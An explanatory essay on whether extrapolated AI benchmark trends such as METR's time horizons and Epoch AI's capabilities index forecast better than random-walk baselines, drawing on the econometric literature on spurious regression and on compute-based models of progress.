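# Do forecasts from AI benchmark trends beat a random walk, or is their apparent skill spurious?

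## Benchmark records, fitted trends and what it means to beat a random walk

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, and benchmark forecasting extends the history of those scores into the future. The usual method is to plot the best scores against the models' release dates, fit a line through the points, and extend it one or five years ahead. The line often fits very well, but how much that means is in dispute, because a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step, can also produce a good fit. Benchmark forecasts beat a random walk if extending the line predicts future scores more accurately than using only the latest score and, perhaps, the average pace so far.

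### What a benchmark history looks like

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes an index covering well over a hundred models, but its current trend line is fitted to only 13 of them, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These came out at irregular intervals (16 days between two of them, more than three months between others), and the gains from one to the next ranged from 0.3 to 6 points. The fit leaves out every other model released in those 21 months because each scored below the best so far. It therefore uses only the frontier record, the series of best scores to date. This series cannot fall, by construction, so its rise is very weak evidence about anything.

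Each score also has a margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That margin of about 3 points either way is larger than the average step from one record to the next, which is a little over 2 points.

A single benchmark also has a short useful life. When models can do none of its tasks, or nearly all of them, their scores are too similar to show which model is better. Most of the argument about long trends therefore concerns two measures designed to outlast individual benchmarks.

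### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, expresses what a model can do in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The easiest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Among the harder ones is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and for each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its chance of success:

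p = S(β(log h − log t)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h, the model's time horizon, is the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long a model can run unattended.

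Estimates of individual horizons are rough, with error bars that have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, according to a later METR note by one of the paper's main authors. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope, because an unluckily easy batch of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports them. After allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, it found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

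In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged task suite, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In February, METR described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. The last model added to the chart of horizons against release dates was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which the log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists on 8 May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

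Long time horizons are hard to estimate because there are few very long tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed, and that models now solve so many of these tasks that they barely constrain the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also start to matter. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. There is therefore good reason to leave models above the 16-hour mark out of a trend fit, since their estimated horizons depend heavily on such choices and they are at the end of the record, where points affect the slope most.

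METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version of the plot adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. The chart is therefore current again, but its mix of tasks differs from the old chart's, so joining the two would take some care.

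### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's answer to short-lived benchmarks is to join many of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single equation to all of them:

score = S(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled, regularly updated version of this scale. It assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false but adopt for simplicity. Unlike hours, ECI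 points have no meaning outside the index.

In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 still held the ECI record it had set on 9 June. Claude Opus 5 came closest among later releases, scoring 161.6 in late July, when the trend line was at 163.7. Epoch AI estimates that the line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models released before or alongside the first "reasoning" models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering.

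Neither the time horizon nor the ECI uses release dates in its calculation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that dates enter the METR chart only when someone plots the points, so the growth is an empirical finding. The statisticians at least did not build a straight-line trend into the estimates.

### Making a trend forecast

A forecaster first chooses a scale on which the history looks straight. For time horizons this is a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples, and for the ECI it is the index itself. The choice matters because equal distances on a scale can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though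 both are tenfold increases.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted an ordinary least-squares line to the points against release date and found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They computed the interval by randomly resampling the tasks and runs thousands of times. It therefore reflects how the slope might change with a different set of tasks, but not how it might change if the same underlying process had produced a different history of releases, which is the uncertainty at issue in the random-walk question.

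The last step is to extend the line. Kwa and colleagues did this to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. The date depends partly on the starting point. If one starts at o3's own 110 minutes and applies the 207-day doubling time, 167 hours is 6.5 doublings away and would be reached at the end of 2028. But o3 lies above the fitted line, so the line itself reaches 167 hours later, in 2030 according to the METR author's note. Both forecasts use the same slope, but the earlier one assumes that o3's lead over the trend will last.

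Forecasters of advanced AI rely on such trend lines, as Cotra did in January 2026 when setting out expectations for the end of that year. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's work as a key guide for large investments and policy debates, and they say the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, US senator Bernie Sanders and others.

### Random walks and trends

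Whether a lead like o3's lasts is what separates the two standard models of a rising series. A random walk with drift follows

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ

where yₜ is the record at step t, eₜ is an unpredictable step that averages zero, and μ, the drift, is the average amount gained per step. A trend-stationary series follows

yₜ = a + bt + uₜ

where a + bt is a fixed line and uₜ is a deviation that fades, so that the series keeps coming back to the line.

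How fast deviations fade is a matter of autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past values. In the simplest case

uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

and φ is the share of this period's deviation that survives into the next. With φ at 0.5, half of it is gone after one step. With φ at exactly 1, nothing ever fades, and the series has a unit root: a shock to it is never undone. Put φ = 1 into the trend equation, subtract the previous period, and the result is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ, a random walk with drift b. The two models belong to one family, and a single number separates them.

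Suppose an imaginary index starts at 100 and gains one point a month through month 9. In month 10 an unusually good model lifts it to 114, 4 points above its trend of 110. If the index is trend-stationary with φ = 0.5, the surplus halves each month, and the best forecast for month 20 is 120, the same as without the surprise. If it is a random walk with a drift of 1, the surplus persists and the best forecast is 124.

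The two models differ even more in their uncertainty. Suppose future monthly surprises are typically 2 points. Under the random walk, the surprises accumulate, and the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the time ahead, to 4 points after four months and 8 after sixteen. Under the trend-stationary model, the typical error levels off at about 2.3 points, provided the forecaster knows the trend line.

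Epoch AI's published forecast has the shape that the trend-stationary model implies. Its 90% band for the next record-setter widens from about 8 points at the last record in June 2026 to about 10 at the start of 2027, when the trend line reaches 170. The band allows for error in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line, but not for the possibility that there is no such line. A forecast can therefore have a good centre and a poor band, so the two have to be judged separately.

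### Skill against which baseline

Predictive skill is always relative to some simpler forecast, the baseline. A common definition is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

so that 1 is perfection, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. "Random walk" can mean either of two baselines. The no-change forecast says the next value will equal the last one, which is the best one can do for a random walk without drift. The drift forecast adds the average past rate of change times the time ahead.

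In the imaginary index, whether a fitted line beats a random walk depends on whether the random walk includes drift. At month 10, the no-change forecast for month 20 is 114. The average past gain is 1.4 points a month, so the drift forecast is 128. A least-squares line through the eleven values, its slope raised slightly by the last point, gives about 123. If the index turns out to be 126, the no-change forecast misses by 12 points, the line by 3 and the drift forecast by 2. The line's skill is then 75% against the no-change forecast and minus 50% against the drift forecast.

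The no-change forecast is especially easy to beat for a frontier record. The record never falls, so that forecast can only be right or too low, and almost any upward line will beat it while progress continues. The drift forecast is harder to beat because it already includes the average pace of past gains. A trend line can beat it only if the record tends to move back towards the line, or if fitting all the points gives a better estimate of the pace than using only the first and last.

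There are three views of what the good fits mean. The first is that the apparent skill is spurious, because a short rising series will fit a line well whatever produced it, so neither the fit nor a few successful extrapolations are evidence of a lasting trend. The second is that the trends have real causes, such as growing computing power and research effort, and will continue as long as those causes do. The third is that progress is a random walk with drift, with a real average pace but no line to return to. If so, forecasts should start from the latest record, and most published error bands are too narrow.

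An obvious test is to generate many artificial random walks that resemble a benchmark's history and see how often a trend fits and forecasts them as well as it does the real data. No published study appears to have done this for AI benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian's list of earlier critiques of the METR chart includes no such test, though much of that criticism has appeared on blogs and forums, where one would be easy to miss.

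## The view that the apparent skill is spurious

The usual measures of fit and significance assume that each observation adds new information. This is false for a series that moves gradually, because each value mostly repeats the one before. June's best score is May's plus, at most, a small gain, so 13 points on a chart of record scores can provide far less evidence than 13 separate experiments. On the sceptical view, a close fit to such points is almost no evidence about future scores. The argument for this view comes from a century of work in statistics and econometrics.

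### Nonsense correlations

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the British statistician Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. If the 46 pairs of figures had been independent, chance correlations would typically have been about 0.15, and the odds against 0.95 would have been many millions to one. Yule still considered the correlation sheer nonsense. Both series had fallen for most of the period, and he saw no causal link between them, even an indirect one.

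A common explanation then was that time influenced both series, but Yule could not accept time itself as a cause. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would vanish in a much longer record, and that the standard formula gave a badly wrong estimate of how often such flukes occur. The formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's, which was plainly untrue of both series.

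Yule compared two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a tenth of a cycle, both waves are nearly straight, so their correlation is usually close to +1 or −1. If such short windows are chosen at random, the most common correlations are those furthest from the true value of zero. Benchmark histories may be similarly short windows. Six or seven years of time horizons could be part of a curve whose shape only becomes clear over decades, since a short piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight.

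*Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) describes how Yule also made artificial series by shuffling playing cards. Correlations between independent series of random numbers stayed near zero, but those between independent random walks were often close to 1.

### Regressions between random walks

Half a century later, Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the standard test fails. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long, and fitted a line predicting one walk in each pair from the other. For each pair they computed the t-statistic, which is the estimated slope divided by its standard error (the amount by which the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample). By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant. Unrelated data should produce a significant result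 only 5% of the time, but about three quarters of these pairs did.

The t-statistics averaged 4.5 in absolute value, where 0.8 would have been normal. The standard errors were therefore too small by a factor of about 5.6, and a t-statistic needed to reach about 11, in absolute value, to be significant. Adding predictors made the problem worse. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, 96% of the regressions looked significant. Their average R², the share of a series' variation that the regression accounts for, was 0.59 even after the usual correction for the number of predictors.

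Granger and Newbold's warning sign is a high R² together with a low Durbin–Watson statistic:

d = Σ(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)² ÷ Σuₜ²

Here uₜ is the residual, the distance between the value at step t and the fitted line. The statistic d is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when each residual is nearly the same as the last, because the differences in the numerator are then tiny. In the simulations with a single predictor, d averaged 0.32.

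One of Granger and Newbold's real examples, a regression relating British consumption to spending and the money stock from 1947 to 1962, had an R² of 0.99 and a d of 0.59. When the same regression used year-to-year changes instead of levels, the corrected R² fell to just below zero and d rose to 2.21. They recommended looking at changes whenever a series is strongly autocorrelated, though not as a universal solution. In their simulations, regressions on the changes in random walks gave false positives between 2% and 10% of the time, close to the rate the test is designed to give.

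More data does not help if the regression stays in levels. Phillips proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1986) that for two unrelated random walks, the t-statistic grows without limit as the record gets longer, while d falls towards zero. The estimated slope stays random however long the record, because both series keep wandering, whereas with ordinary unrelated data it would approach zero. The textbook standard error still shrinks, because its formula treats every new value as independent evidence. The t-statistic therefore grows with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data roughly doubles it. With a long enough record, the test is almost certain to find a relation that does not exist.

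### A random walk against the calendar

Benchmark forecasters usually regress a record on time rather than on another random walk, but the result is similar. Nelson and Kang found in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that regressing a random walk with no drift on time gives an R² of about 0.44 at any sample length, and that the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

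In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) fitted a line to 150 values of a driftless random walk. The line had an R² of 0.66 and a t-statistic of 16.9, with a Durbin–Watson statistic of only 0.16. When they repeated this 1,000 times, a test that should have found a false trend in 10% of cases found one in 91%.

The formula for the fitted slope shows where the standard error goes wrong:

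fitted slope = true slope + Σ(t − t̄)uₜ ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

In this formula, uₜ is the deviation from the true line and t̄ is the midpoint of the record. A positive deviation tilts the fitted line up if it comes late in the record and down if it comes early. If the deviations are independent, their effects mostly cancel. The textbook standard error assumes this, and equals the typical residual divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)².

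Deviations that persist from one step to the next cancel much less than independent ones. A series that is above its true line at one step is probably still above it at the next, so neighbouring deviations tilt the fitted line the same way, and its slope varies more than the standard error formula implies. The fitted line also follows the series as it drifts, which makes the residuals smaller than the true deviations and lowers the standard error further.

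For a random walk with N equally spaced values, the two effects together make the textbook standard error too small by a factor of roughly √(1.5N), which is about 4 for 13 values and 15 for 150. In Stock and Watson's example, the fitted slope was 0.069 per step, or 17 textbook standard errors from zero. But slopes fitted to driftless walks of that length and step size typically differ from zero by about 0.09, so the fitted slope is not evidence of drift.

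The residuals are also misleading because a random walk appears to move in cycles once a fitted line is subtracted from it, as Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*. The strongest apparent cycle lasts 0.83 of the length of the record, whatever that length is. On a chart running from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025, that cycle would last about five years, with some years above the line and some below. If it was rising at the end of the chart, it would look like a recent acceleration.

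Forecasters also can't rely on the usual significance tests to reveal that they have mistaken a random walk for a trend. Phillips and Durlauf (1988) proved in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* that standard F tests, which extend the t-test to several coefficients, are poor at distinguishing a fixed trend from a random walk. They found the Durbin–Watson statistic much more informative.

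### What benchmark fits would look like

A frontier record never falls, so it should be compared with a random walk with drift, and drift raises the R² further. The spread due to drift grows in proportion to the length of the record, while the spread due to random wandering grows only with the square root of the length. In a long record the drift dominates, and R² approaches 1. This also happens when one drifting walk is regressed on another, unrelated one. In a simulation in MathWorks' *Time Series Regression IV*, with series of 100 values, R² rose steadily as the drift increased from zero to 0.3 of a typical step. For unrelated series that did not wander, R² almost never exceeded 0.1.

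Epoch AI's trend line fits about as well as one would expect if scores followed a random walk with drift, so its fit is no reason to prefer a fixed line. The line rises about 24 points over 21 months, and the 8-point width of its 90% band implies that models typically deviate from it by about 2.4 points. Those figures correspond to an R² of about 0.9. A line fitted to a random walk of 13 equally spaced values, the same number as Epoch AI's line has, would have an R² of around 0.94 if the walk's steps typically differed from its average gain by as much as the gain itself.

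A high R² is even less informative for METR's chart because the chart covers such a wide range, nearly 12 doublings from GPT-2 to o3. If models were spread evenly over that range and typically missed the trend line by a factor of 2, R² would still be about 0.92. At METR's original pace, a factor of 2 amounts to almost seven months, which is a large error for anyone trying to predict when AI will reach a given capability.

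The Durbin–Watson statistic is also less useful here than in economics. For 13 values from a random walk with drift, it averages a little over 1 rather than close to 0, because the fitted line accounts for much of the movement in such a short series. A value of 1 is suspicious, but a series this short could produce it by chance even if the residuals were independent. The statistic also assumes equal intervals between observations, but the record-setters in Epoch AI's data came at irregular intervals.

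So the sceptic is right that a straight-looking chart cannot show whether a benchmark record returns to a trend line after departing from it. Forecasts from that line may still be good.

### Modelling the errors

The economist Bennett McCallum argued in 2010 that the spurious regression problem largely disappears once the analyst models the autocorrelated errors, as textbooks have long advised. In the standard method, the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure, the analyst fits the line and uses the residuals to estimate φ, the share of each deviation that carries over into the next period. The analyst then subtracts φ times the previous value from each value of both series and fits the line again. If the estimate of φ is 1, this second fit uses the changes from one period to the next, as Granger and Newbold recommended.

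McCallum is right to object to treating spurious t-statistics as an unavoidable feature of trending data. For trend lines, though, the correction depends on estimating φ well, and the residuals give a poor estimate because the fitted line has already removed much of the wandering. With 13 values from a random walk, where φ is 1, the estimate is usually about one half or lower. An analyst would then conclude that at least half of any lead over the trend disappears by the next step, when none of it does.

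Nelson and Kang found that the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure only partly removed the bias towards finding a trend. Canjels and Watson (1994) studied how to estimate the slope of a trend when φ is at or near 1, and concluded that the practical version of the procedure has poor properties. Correcting for autocorrelation is better than ignoring it, but the correction cannot be relied on to give an accurate standard error for records as short as the benchmark ones. Formal tests of whether φ equals 1, such as the Dickey–Fuller test, rely on the same few residuals.

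### Accurate forecasts from spurious regressions

Another reply is that a regression can be spurious without its forecasts being ruined. Martínez-Rivera, Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2012), in *Spurious forecasts?*, compared regressions on an unrelated series with regressions on a truly related one. When both series followed fixed trends, the spurious regression had a typical error of about 1.4, against 1.0 for the correct one, and the gap did not widen as the samples grew from 50 values to 1,000. The unrelated series tracked time with a little noise, and because the target also rose steadily, a straight line could convert one into the other.

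The result fails for random walks, where the spurious regression's typical error was 1.9 with 50 values and 8.2 with 1,000, while the correct regression's stayed at 1.0. When the trend changed slope and the regression did not allow for the change, the error was even larger, rising from 3.5 to nearly 60. A defender of benchmark forecasts therefore cannot use this result without first showing that the records are trend-stationary and that the trend's slope has not changed, both of which are disputed.

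Phillips, whose 1986 proof did much to establish the problem, later argued in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that a regression of a random walk on functions of time can be a valid representation of the walk. On this view, which Ventosa-Santaulària summarises, the fitted trend is a kind of coordinate system for describing the path the series took. But the coefficients are random, so another run of the same process would need different ones. A trend that validly describes the past in this sense may therefore not predict the next few years, and Martínez-Rivera and colleagues note that Phillips himself remained sceptical about using such trends to predict.

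Phillips (2010) argues in *The Mysteries of Trend* that economists understand trends so poorly that every trend model is misspecified to some degree, yet such models are "far from useless". Their forecasts tend to drift away from the incoming data as the horizon grows, and Phillips advises adapting the model quickly when that happens.

A dubious trend can still forecast well, as the price of Bitcoin shows. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) examines the popular claim that the price grows as a power of the time since Bitcoin began, which would appear as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Fitted to 5,699 daily prices from 2010 to 2026, the power law has an R² of 0.96 and an exponent of about 5.6.

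The power law did badly as a law, because reasonable changes to the starting date altered the exponent by nearly a factor of three. Standard checks on the residuals also could not distinguish it from a combination of three S-shaped curves, which fitted the historical data better.

Baquero and Menezes then fitted each model to the data up to one of 11 yearly cutoffs, from 2014 to 2024, and scored its forecasts of the following months. At one to three months, the no-change forecast was the most accurate. At 12 to 24 months, the power law beat every standard baseline, including a random walk with drift, by a statistically significant margin. The stack of S-curves, which had fit the data best, was among the least accurate long-range forecasters.

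This is good evidence that forecasts can be useful even when the structure behind them is weak, and that the model that fits best may not forecast best. It is weaker evidence about trend lines in general. The eleven yearly cutoffs contain only five or six separate two-year periods, and people proposed the power law after seeing years of the prices later used to test it. The shape of the curve may also explain much of the win. A power law's percentage growth slows over time, while a drift forecast on a logarithmic scale projects the average past growth rate, including Bitcoin's explosive early years. The power law may therefore have won largely because Bitcoin's growth did slow, whether or not the price tended to return to the curve.

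### The central forecast and the claimed certainty

We can calculate how much accuracy a trend forecast loses if the record is really a random walk with drift. Our example is an imaginary record of 13 equally spaced values that gains 2 points a step on average, with each step typically differing from that average by 2 points. A forecaster who wrongly believes the record follows a fixed line fits one by least squares and extends it. The table gives the typical error in points. The last column gives the error the forecaster would expect from the textbook formula, which treats the residuals as independent.

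| Steps ahead | Fitted line | Drift forecast | Textbook formula for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 3.4 |

The line's central forecast performs quite well. Its slope is an unbiased estimate of the drift, so its forecasts are not systematically too high or too low. One step ahead, its typical error is 50% larger than the drift forecast's because the line doesn't start from the record's current value. Twelve steps ahead, its error is only 8% larger because future surprises matter much more than the starting point. A few successful long-range extrapolations are therefore poor evidence for a fixed line, because they would be nearly as likely if the record were a random walk with drift.

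The stated uncertainty is much worse. At twelve steps, the formula gives a typical error of 3.4 points, but the actual typical error is 10.6, so an error band based on the formula would be about a third as wide as it should be.

The central forecast itself would be spurious if the record had no drift. In the same example without drift, the line's typical error at twelve steps would still be 10.6 points, against 6.9 for the no-change forecast, so following the trend would make the forecast less accurate. However, a frontier record cannot be a driftless random walk, because it never falls. A forecaster might instead wrongly conclude from the chart that the past pace will continue.

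Stock and Watson show how large the errors from that mistake can be. They fitted one line to US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, and extended both to 1987. The two forecasts were far from each other and from the actual figure, and the error bands did not reliably show the range of outcomes. A drift forecast made at the same dates would have had much the same problem, because it would also have projected a decade's average growth into years when growth was different.

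## The view that the trends reflect real and continuing causes

Defenders of benchmark trends can agree with Yule that time itself is not a cause. In their view, the release date is a proxy for things that make models better and have grown or improved steadily for years: training compute (the computing power used to train a model), spending on it, training data and algorithms. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the compute behind the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, doubling every 6 to 10 months. The time horizon doubled about every 7 months over much the same period.

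As with Yule's marriages and deaths, the resemblance proves little by itself. The defenders need a reason to think that one produces the other.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a model with two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is an algorithmic multiplier. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

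dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, λ sets how much that compute helps, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. When E grows at a steady rate, A soon grows at λ/β times that rate.

The next step is to take growth rates in the first equation:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon, the percentage it gains from 1% more training compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, then C and E grow at the same rate as the total, and

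growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must also have been roughly constant, which requires F to be a power law, with Y proportional to (AC)^γ. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The derivation is sound, but the second equation is a strong assumption because it leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems accelerate AI research without needing more compute. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth alone still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter much more. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research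 likely once time horizons reached tens of hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's was already about 12 hours. The assumption may therefore fail in the years the model is meant to forecast.

### The test within model families

The two trends alone can't show that compute is the cause, because anything else that grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025 would fit the equations equally well. Whitfill and colleagues get better evidence by comparing models of different sizes within a family. They use Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and within each family the models came out together and share the same algorithms. If the power law is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families.

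Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope relating time horizon to compute accounted for 91% of the variation within groups. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied. Adjusting for this raised the share to 95%. The estimated elasticity was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

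This is stronger evidence than any fit against release dates. The models in a family have the same release date, so two series drifting upwards over the years can't explain the result. It is also close to an experiment, because the developers varied compute and kept the algorithms almost the same. But there are only two families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. A curve that flattens as compute grows also fits slightly better than the straight line.

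At this elasticity, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would lengthen the time horizon about 65-fold, or six doublings, but the horizon doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2 and o3. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to algorithmic progress, which they calculated from the size of the gap instead of measuring directly. Their estimate, a factor of 3.5 a year, closely matches an earlier one, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the match is not very informative. They therefore attribute about half of the growth to a cause that they inferred and then assumed to depend on compute.

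### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Their model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the flattening curve suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

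A mechanism fitted to a known trend only has to account for existing data. Predicting how the trend will bend is much harder, and this model does make such a prediction. That prediction cannot be tested while compute grows at its old rate, because the model then gives the same forecast as a straight-line extrapolation.

### Why fewer errors per step mean longer tasks

The compute model does not explain why the time horizon should follow a power law. One explanation starts from the steps in a task. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails each with probability ε, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

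n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q ÷ ε

For a 50% success rate, the number of steps n is about 0.69/ε, where ε is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. In the following example, each step takes a human one minute, and the error rate halves every 207 days to match METR's doubling time for the horizon.

| Days from start | Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
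| 0 | 99% | 69 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 207 | 99.5% | 138 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 414 | 99.75% | 277 minutes | 89 minutes |
| 621 | 99.875% | 554 minutes | 178 minutes |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that progress on benchmarks of short tasks can seem to be levelling off while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially. That length can grow eightfold even when accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point.

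*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. This model also explains why METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 207 and 204 days respectively. But it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found it to be only a quarter to a sixth.

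Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure per minute (the hazard) probably falls during a task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others but each has a constant hazard, the combined curve looks the same as if the hazard were falling. The trend holds in either case. Halving every hazard exactly doubles the horizon under Zhao's mixture of tasks, and more than doubles it if the hazard does fall during each task.

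Zhao's experiments are a bigger problem for the step model. In all four, which used two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. A step can therefore be harder when it is part of a longer task, and a gain in accuracy on short tasks may not carry over fully to long ones.

Real models also recover from errors, so ε has to mean the chance of an error that the model never repairs. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that an early GPT-4 model had got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) allows for dependence between steps by multiplying the chances of doing each step well enough, given success on the earlier ones. This removed a pattern in METR's residuals in which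 groups of models deviated together, but a similar pattern among tasks remained.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) links growth in compute to growth in time horizon. The error rate typically falls as a power of compute, and compute has grown exponentially, so the error rate falls exponentially over time and the time horizon rises exponentially.

Growth in training compute can explain the shape of the trend in time horizons, but not its speed. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law for language models, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At the rate of compute growth that Kwa and colleagues report, that would take between three and five and a half years, whereas the time horizon doubled in seven months. Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity implies that only 4.6 times as much compute is needed.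 Models' errors on METR's tasks must therefore have fallen much faster than this scaling law predicts from compute alone. Two likely reasons are better algorithms and the recent practice of training models by trial and error to carry out long sequences of actions.

### METR's checks on its own trend

Kwa and colleagues first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks that take humans a minute or more, and got very wide error bars. To measure GPT-2 and other early models, they then wrote 66 tasks that take seconds, without looking at how AI models performed on them. This let them check whether the recent trend, extended into the past, roughly matches the older one. Without the short tasks, the time horizon doubled every 172 days from 2023 to 2025, compared with every 207 days for the full record from 2019, a difference within the margin of error.

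This was a real test, though a loose one, because the early models could have landed far from the extended line. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the two doubling times imply total growth that differs by a factor of almost 3. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, which would have fit the earlier models badly. This is some evidence that the average pace lasted for six years, contrary to the view that the trend is spurious. But a random walk with constant drift would usually pass the same test, since its average pace is also the same in both periods.

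The second check was a sensitivity analysis of the date when models would reach a one-month time horizon. Kwa and colleagues perturbed the data 10,000 times for each source of error, varying the tasks, runs, models, human timings and statistical settings. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the trend since 2024 changed the forecast more, putting half the probability in 2027 or earlier.

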